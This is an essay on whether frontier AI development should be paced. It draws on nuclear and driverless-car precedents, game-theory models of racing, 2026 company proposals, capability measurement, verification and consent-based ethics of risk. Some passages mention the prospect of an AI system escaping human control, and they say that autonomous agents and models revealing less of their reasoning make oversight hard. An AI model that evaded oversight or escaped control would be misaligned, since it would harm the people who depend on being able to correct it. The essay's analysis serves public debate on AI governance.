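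Even so, the estimate would have to be far too high for the accident itself to have done more harm. The UN-backed Chernobyl Forum expected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation, and some estimates for a wider population reach 60,000. If 60,000 people each lost 40 years, the total would be 2.4 million years of life, less than 1% of the estimated loss from air pollution.

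The calculation leaves out meltdowns that the unbuilt reactors might have had, which Makarin and colleagues could not estimate rigorously. But they also found that operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors have more accidents. The reaction against nuclear power may therefore have made the remaining plants more dangerous.

Chernobyl was one of several causes of the slowdown. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, although plants already under construction kept opening for years. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and construction was becoming more expensive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as just one factor.

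The effects of accidents and precautions are also hard to compare, because accidents lead to new precautions. US regulators take six to seven years to approve a nuclear plant and often add requirements during construction. Makarin and colleagues describe two reactors in the state of Georgia whose estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors have taken only four to six years to build. After an accident, a frightened government may write worse rules than it would have written before.

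Other interests can exploit the fear. Makarin and colleagues found that American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies cast more votes against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but were no more likely than their colleagues to raise other safety issues. In his essay for The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford uses the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between people who want to block a competitor and people who are sincerely concerned about safety.

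The damage from a driverless taxi accident was more confined to the company involved. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxis.

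Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, kept its permits and expanded. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo had tested its cars for years before carrying paying passengers and had added cities gradually, so its success is some evidence that caution can help a business. But it also started earlier and had a richer parent company, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of caution.

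Waymo's cars have made dangerous mistakes too. In December 2025 it announced a software recall because some of them had illegally passed stopped school buses, but its service continued. Cruise may have suffered more because regulators no longer believed what it told them. Scale may also explain the difference from nuclear power, since one injured pedestrian is a much smaller shock than radioactive fallout across a continent.

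### Trust and the use of AI

An accident can also slow a technology by making people unwilling to use it. If a lack of trust is holding AI back, safety measures could speed up its benefits. For a study published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. About two-thirds of employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. A lack of trust evidently doesn't stop people from using AI when a mistake seems unlikely to matter much.

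Trust in AI and use of it tend to go together across countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and people in emerging economies also used it more. We can't tell from the survey whether trust leads people to use AI or using it leads them to trust it.

AI adoption has been slower in medicine, policing and transport, where mistakes matter more. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss roughly 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to understand, so their failures are harder to anticipate. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which criticises the essay for understating AI's impact,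 accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a sepsis prediction tool shows why an organisation might be right to hesitate. The tool seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In past records, a prescription was a strong sign of sepsis, but it was no help in warning a doctor who had not yet noticed the disease.

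The need for safety also slows learning. The AI system AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without hurting anyone. Developing self-driving cars has taken more than two decades, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to attempt.

Stricter rules would not necessarily speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often enforces the slower pace, and they take seriously the concern that existing rules for high-risk AI are too burdensome. If a hospital rejects a tool because it misses sick patients, better testing could help the tool spread. But if the tool already works and the hospital is waiting for approval, more testing would only prolong the wait.

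### How far this evidence applies to AI

These comparisons are reasonable for many uses of AI. A faulty hiring tool or diagnostic system harms particular people, and its maker can withdraw it, repair it and pay compensation. Rogers's results suggest that once people understand how such a tool fails, governments could rely more on lawsuits and less on approval before sale.

His results support the opposite conclusion for frontier models. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices with a long history of use, and took nearly a decade to reclassify contact lenses. Frontier developers replace their models within months, often before anyone fully understands how the old ones fail. Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent against catastrophic risk. Small device makers could avoid large damages through bankruptcy, and if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, even the largest developer could not pay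 for the harm.

Studies of innovation are also poor at detecting the benefits of preventing rare disasters. Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Even without the rule, there would be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years, so a researcher comparing places with and without it would usually see only its drawbacks. The rule could still be worth having if the catastrophe were bad enough.

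The most important difference is that people could recover and learn from nearly all the failures in this record. This was true even of Chernobyl, where the emergency response and clean-up required more than 500,000 workers and an estimated $68 billion. In Belarus, where most of the fallout landed, spending related to the accident fell from 22% of the national budget in 1991 to 6% by 2002. Engineers studied the other reactors of the same type and corrected their design. If a pathogen spread around the world, or an AI system escaped all human control, people might be unable to withdraw the product and try again.

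The argument that accidents slow progress more than precautions do also depends on people being able to recover. It applies to an accident that frightens the public into stopping a technology but leaves society intact. AI's accidents so far have been less serious than that, and the break-ins of 2026 delayed developers by weeks. At the other extreme, human extinction would leave nobody to recover. A serious AI accident between these extremes could harm the whole industry, as Chernobyl harmed nuclear power. Western nuclear companies lost business after Chernobyl even though they had not built the reactor that exploded. A careful AI developer could likewise suffer for a careless rival's accident, which reduces the benefit it gets from its own spending on prevention.

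## Why competition makes caution costly

A developer that delays a model to make it safer loses time and sales, while everyone the model might have harmed shares the benefit. If a rival's model causes the catastrophe that the delay was meant to prevent, the delay achieves little. Safety can therefore help a society progress and still hurt any company that pursues it alone.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safety "does not stand in the way of progress". Less than three months later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman stressed how much the September pause had set the company back against its competitors. The two statements are consistent because Lehane was writing about AI as a whole, and Altman and Brockman about one company.

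### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose between racing and pacing (deliberately limiting how fast capability grows). Neither knows what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and measure how good the result is for a developer, counting its profits and its share of any catastrophe.

| Game | Both pace | Both race | Only one races |
|---|---|---|---|
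| Stag hunt | 4 each | 2 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 each | 2 each | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the stag hunt, a developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing pays 4*p* on average and racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pacing is better when

$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

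Two developers who would both prefer to pace may still race because each puts the chance that the other will pace at only 60%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing themselves.

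The games differ only in *T*, the payoff from racing alone. Pacing is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2/(6 − *T*). When *T* is 3, a developer needs to be 67% sure that its rival will pace, and when *T* is 3.8, it needs to be 91% sure. Once *T* reaches 4, pacing is never the better choice.

### Whether AI is a stag hunt

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the AI race is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) describe one race between American companies inside another between the United States and China. They argue that in both races a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. If so, the players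 need only assurance that the others will slow down too, which requires a way to verify it and a witness they all believe. They want a global citizens' assembly to be that witness.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the more pessimistic reading. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, citing "intense competitive pressure" that stops any company from slowing alone. But a company gains nothing by pacing alone in either game, so we can't tell from this pressure which one the companies are playing. We would need to know what a company would do if it were certain its rivals would pace.

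There is little evidence on whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A player in a stag hunt would adopt the same policy, staying careful only while others do. But when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, Anthropic did not pause in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed a slowdown in September, but their statements don't settle the question, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants the other to slow down.

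Landemore and Tang are probably right about any developer that expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster for itself. But a developer that thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous will value racing alone at more than 4. If even one of the two thinks this way, it will race whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, will race as well. Assurance can't solve that problem, but a penalty could. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for racing alone would lower its payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect.

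Verification can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers face the same choice many times. Suppose each developer paces until it catches the other racing, then races in every round after that. A developer that cheats gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so it should expect to lose more than it gains as long as the chance of another round is above one third. But the first company to build superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, and then there would be no later round in which to punish it.

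### How a close race reduces safety

Pacing and racing are extremes, and a real developer can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

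Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The rival would then get about *s* − Δ on average, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

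or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 70%. It falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.3 or less.

More competitors make the race more dangerous. If teams with complete enmity have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and must choose their safety levels before they know any team's capability, even their own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

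Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If the same two teams learn both capabilities before they choose, the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because teams that discover they are nearly level give up almost all their safety to stay ahead. This result counts against asking AI companies to publish their progress. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and an agreement to limit capability is hard to write unless the parties can measure it. The model also has a single winner and assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although the inexpensive filters of recent years did not. Its percentages illustrate whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and are not forecasts.

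### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
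- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed another look.

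Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord can help in a stag hunt by making each company more confident that the others will cooperate, but it doesn't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

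At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build a stronger one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successors, compared with Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

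The gap between 14 days and 60 is about what we would expect from the games, because a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too. But Anthropic acted on its own, and so did OpenAI when it paused, which shows that a small amount of caution is possible even without an agreement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading proves little.

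Amodei argues that caution can benefit a company through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a good reputation adds a fixed bonus to the payoff for pacing. A bonus of more than 1 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a bonus of more than 2 makes pacing the best choice even against a rival that races. Recruits in AI may well value safety that much. But they can reward only the practices they can see, and Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it leads the field, which also speeds the field up.

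Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's plan in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30. They credit competition with driving progress, giving people a choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they want to keep it but have developers follow shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

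### The dispute over how to measure capability

A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Split a text into *N* tokens (words or parts of words), and let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at each point. Then

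$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

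Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

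OpenAI's history supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss could slow progress. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, he found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models in the group, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, improvements that now take a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov calls this the most that a limit could achieve, and he doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.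 Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect, so a limit on loss could be useful as part of an agreement that also covered reinforcement learning.

### Rivalry with China

The usual argument against any binding American limit is that China would overtake the United States. China's foreign ministry gave this argument some support when it accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. A leader that paused alone would soon lose its lead, as *Agreements Have a Clock* describes, and much of the danger would remain.

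But a government willing to join a verified slowdown might also refuse to announce one first. White reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party because of cyberattacks. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These reports suggest that both governments fear accidents, which must be true if the race between them is a stag hunt, though neither report amounts to an agreement to slow down.

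Amodei wants the United States to seek this coordination while keeping its export controls. In the racing model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, so controls that hold China back could make AI safer. But they could also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5. The controls help only if they raise the lead by a larger proportion than enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

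### Antitrust law

Competition law creates a different problem for agreements between American companies. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions are no defence, as a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding learned when it lost in the Supreme Court in 1978. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous.

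Agreements on how to test models are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements on how capable models may be, because shared standards don't by themselves reduce what companies offer. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits individually. Separate promises are probably safer legally than a joint agreement, but they give rivals less assurance because each company can withdraw its own. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. Congress could also exempt a particular agreement.

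The antitrust objection is substantive because companies that are legally allowed to agree to slow down can use the agreement to keep out newcomers or raise prices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

### Checking that developers keep their promises

Each of these plans depends on somebody noticing when a company cheats. Under OpenAI's proposal, each developer measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way, so the scores can't be compared between companies. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could test them all on the same secret text and score them per character instead of per token. That would make the scores comparable, but it would not reveal a model that a company had hidden.

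A waiting period is harder to check. An outsider can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers used that model last week to design the next one. Embedded evaluators might see this, but *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies run thousands of partly autonomous agents, which makes their work extremely difficult to review as it happens. Models also now reveal less about how they reach their answers.

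Rivals have to trust the evaluators as well. Mills describes concern that some evaluators are too close to the industry and share its investors and funders. Landemore and Tang add that an evaluator that a company chose, applying limits the company wrote, cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Companies can also withhold access. White notes that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

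Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the stag hunt above, a developer needs to be just over two-thirds sure that its rival is pacing. The required confidence rises steeply as racing alone becomes more attractive. Weak inspection may therefore be enough for a slowdown of a few weeks but useless when a company thinks it is months away from superintelligence.

### Whether a race can be safe at all

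Some people in the industry doubt that companies can develop AI both quickly and safely. Mills cites a forecast that more than $7 trillion will be spent expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, frontier developers have to move faster than their competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to justify enormous valuations to investors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills he does not believe anyone can scale AI up safely. He wants the leading companies to stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir disagreed, saying that people can work out how to do it safely.

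The money is a strong reason to think that the payoff from racing alone is above 4 for at least some companies, but that payoff can change. Companies would gain less from a reckless lead if they had to pay for the harm their models did, or if they lost their licence for breaking a limit. Kokotajlo's doubt is more basic. If no known method can make a much more capable system safe, slowing the race to build one helps only if researchers use the time to find a method or the companies are prepared to stop.

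Even a perfectly enforced agreement between developers might leave the public exposed to too much risk. The two companies would choose the pace that suited them, because the payoffs in both games are theirs alone. People who own no shares in either company would also suffer in any catastrophe, but they are not players in either game.

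## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Two developers could agree on a pace that suits them both and still be gambling with the lives of people who never accepted the bet. Much of the case for public control of AI rests on this complaint. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a serious risk.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they consent, or someone entitled to act for them authorises it.
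3. Billions of people cannot consent one by one.
4. So it is wrong to build frontier AI unless a body entitled to act for everyone authorises it.

The argument doesn't imply that developers should stop permanently, because such a body might allow them to continue. It also doesn't depend on developers being greedy or careless, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would help the patient.

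### Whether building AI imposes a serious risk

The first premise requires much less danger than people tend to assume. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes that the usual proposals for the smallest risk of death worth worrying about are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, more than 10% within a decade, is at least 10,000 times the higher of these limits. Someone who thinks his estimate is a hundred times too high still puts the risk at 0.1%, or 100 times that limit.

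Daniel Castro objected that no data support such figures. But how much evidence people need depends on what they stand to lose. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) goes further and puts the burden of showing that the risks are manageable on those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They may not be able to show this about a system nobody has built, in which case the rule amounts to a ban. Credible evidence of a grave danger seems enough to justify making developers ask permission, but not enough to decide whether they should get it.

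It is harder to say who imposes the risk. If one company stopped, its rivals would carry on, and a careful company can argue that its presence makes the race safer. That may be true of one of them, but every company can make the same argument, and together they create the danger. The first premise is therefore easier to defend for the industry as a whole than for any single developer, and permission would have to cover the whole activity, not just one company's part in it.

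### Aircraft overhead

Every aircraft that flies over a house imposes a tiny risk on the people inside without their consent. If people had an absolute right against all such risks, nobody could fly, drive a car or burn coal. This is a problem for Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives individuals rights so strong that others may not override them merely to do more good. Nozick recognised the problem, but he couldn't simply ignore risks below some threshold. His tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation of rights, so it is hard to see why it should permit imposing a tiny probability of harm.

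Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls Nozick's main answer "cross and compensate". People may cross the boundary that someone's rights create if they compensate that person adequately. Sobel thinks this answer fails even for ordinary pollution, but an airline's insurer can at least pay a family whose house a plane hits. Nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction, so a developer whose product might kill everyone can't use Nozick's answer.

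Judith Jarvis Thomson dealt with the problem by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and I will die without a little of the medicine in your house. I may take it even though it is yours, but I then owe you compensation. If you needed it to stay alive, I could not take it. Thomson concluded that whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good it would do and how much worse off it would leave the person who holds the right.

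She did not think people have a right against mere risk. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that they do, and uses her own ideas to defend it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm is as bad as a certain harm of one unit. One way to write the resulting rule is

$$G > k\,pH$$

where *G* is the good that the action does, *p* the probability of harm, *H* its size, and *k* a number above 1, because the good has to outweigh the burden by a comfortable margin. Flying passes easily because *p* is so small. McCarthy thinks that some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so grave that in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify them.

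Intentions may matter too. Someone driving for pleasure might impose a one in a million chance of death on a person who lives by the road. Playing Russian roulette on that person with a million-chambered gun carries the same risk, but many people would allow the drive and forbid the game. AI developers foresee the danger but don't intend it, so they are more like the driver.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* asks readers to imagine a Toronto fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely step in. But the comparison leaves out the benefit, *G*. Fertiliser is an ordinary product, while AI developers hope to cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. On McCarthy's account, a large enough benefit can justify imposing a risk on people who have not consented. A developer who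 sincerely expects AI to end most disease could therefore conclude that it needs nobody's permission.

This is a real difficulty for the second premise. I think many of its defenders would say the best answer is that the developer is in no position to fill in the formula for everybody else.

An AI company would estimate the benefit and the danger, choose how wide the margin between them should be, and collect the profits if it decided the risk was justified. McCarthy's rule defines when a risk is justified but not who is entitled to judge. The second premise is easier to defend as a rule that no one should be the only judge in their own case when other people's lives are at stake.

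### When a risk is acceptable

Hansson starts from the right that McCarthy defends and asks when something else can override it. He tries a series of rules and repeatedly revises them.

The first rule allows any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, even if this means sacrificing one person for the rest. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so the rule favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

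The opposite rule allows a risk only if it benefits the person who bears it. That would end all road traffic, because a stranger's journey doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Drivers can justify the risk they impose as part of a shared system in which everyone may drive and everyone gains. People can also exchange different risks, as when two towns each put up with a factory whose products the other uses. But a system could leave everyone slightly better off while a lower class did all the dangerous work. Hansson therefore adds fairness and requires "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" refers to anyone exposed to the risk.

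Aviation can pass this test even for someone who never flies, if that person gains enough from other risks that society allows. Frontier AI passes less easily. A global catastrophe would kill a subsistence farmer as surely as an investor in Anthropic, but the farmer may never receive the treatments that AI helps to discover. Developers and governments could help it pass by sharing the gains more widely.

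Hansson also gives a reason not to settle the question by averages, which is how the break-even rule for delay settles it. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. It can't even out in a catastrophe that can happen only once. The average is still useful information, but a person can calculate it correctly and still refuse the gamble.

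Hansson's rule does not mention voting, and a benevolent company could in principle run a fair system that nobody had asked for. An argument from fairness to public authorisation also needs the premises that people disagree about what is fair and that those who bear the risk should have a say in resolving the disagreement.

### From consent to authorisation

The third premise is the least controversial. If everyone had to agree, any one of eight billion people could veto frontier AI, as well as cars and coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable. But reasonable people could give opposite answers about AI, because some look for the best average result and others try to avoid the worst one.

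When people can't consent to a risk, it doesn't follow that someone else may consent for them. Perhaps nobody may impose the risk at all. Authorisation is also a poor substitute for consent, because the people who lose a vote have still not agreed. It has to be justified differently. When people must share a danger and can't agree about it, giving each of them an equal say treats none of them as less important than the others.

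*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that someone who could decide alone has a stronger moral duty to hand the decision over when it affects third parties, they have no reasonable way to opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of a democratic process. A decision that risks extinction meets all three conditions.

The closest parallel is probably a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus, sometimes making it spread more easily, to learn how it might evolve. Even if they are careful and hope to prevent a pandemic, an escape could kill strangers on another continent, and few people would let the laboratory's own board decide whether the experiment was worth the risk. This is a good precedent for requiring permission to build frontier AI, but it doesn't settle whether permission should be granted. A government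 could consistently forbid the virus experiment and approve the AI system, because AI has many more uses.

### *Democratising Risk* and its critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp noted in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that scholars of existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous biological research but not AI research. They had found no convincing argument that AI was harder to stop, and suspected the reason was that these scholars wanted AI more.

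Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second. Cremer and Kemp object to a small group using the approach to choose risks for everyone, though they do not claim that its being a minority view makes it false. They conclude, "Choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour."

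They give three reasons: humanity's future is a shared project, diverse groups make better judgements, and democracy works as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that might kill a large share of them. They therefore want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider policies on existential risk before governments adopt them. The second reason is a claim about competence and needs its own evidence.

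This applies to safety measures as well as to AI. Cremer and Kemp worry that fear of extinction could justify mass surveillance or emergency powers, and they point out that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. On their view, someone who wants a drastic crackdown on AI needs public approval just as a developer does.

Some readers replied that the field was already diverse. Others objected that if donors had to follow a vote, nobody could fund neglected or unpopular ideas, including the few that turn out to be important. That is a strong objection to voting on research grants, but it has little force against voting on risks imposed on other people, because funding an eccentric study usually puts nobody else's life at risk.

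The public can also be too cautious, a weakness of the fail-safe that Cremer and Kemp mention only in passing. They note that many experts say this about nuclear power. If the estimates of deaths from the fossil fuels burned in place of unbuilt reactors are even roughly right, voters who were trying to protect themselves made their air more dangerous.

### A cure withheld by majority vote

A hypothetical country has 100 million people, one million of whom will die without a new drug. Making the drug gives every resident a one in a billion chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1. If the healthy majority voted to ban the drug, the vote would follow democratic procedure but would still be a terrible wrong, because it would let a million people die to avoid a tiny risk.

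Now suppose that making the drug gives every resident a 2% chance of dying. It would kill two million people on average, and the majority would have good reason to refuse. The consent argument handles both cases reasonably well, because the second premise requires the manufacturer to ask only when the risk is serious, and 2% is serious while one in a billion is not. But the example shows that a majority can misuse the power to refuse, so patients need protections, such as courts, that don't depend on winning a vote.

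### Delay also imposes harm

Opponents of a pause can reply that if it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent, stopping AI looks wrong for the same reason as building it. By Bostrom's upper limit, a year's delay might fail to prevent 62 million deaths, and none of the people who died would have agreed to wait.

Most people think that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. Hansson makes a similar point when he says that risks are "taken, run, or imposed" and do not just exist. If Anthropic closed tomorrow and its staff became teachers, a cancer patient whom its models might have helped would have no complaint against the company. It did not give her cancer, and she never had a right to its work. Building and refraining are therefore not symmetrical when a developer chooses for itself. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths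 will reject this distinction, but they would reject the second premise anyway.

A legal pause is different, because a government that stops a willing developer is also acting. Anyone who stops a woman from taking medicine to a sick neighbour without good reason shares the blame if the neighbour dies. But if she can get there in time only by driving through a crowd, the police may stop her, because her neighbour's need doesn't entitle her to endanger other people. A legal pause is more like the police stopping her if the danger from AI is large and waiting would reduce it, and more like stopping her without good reason if the danger is slight or the time would be wasted.

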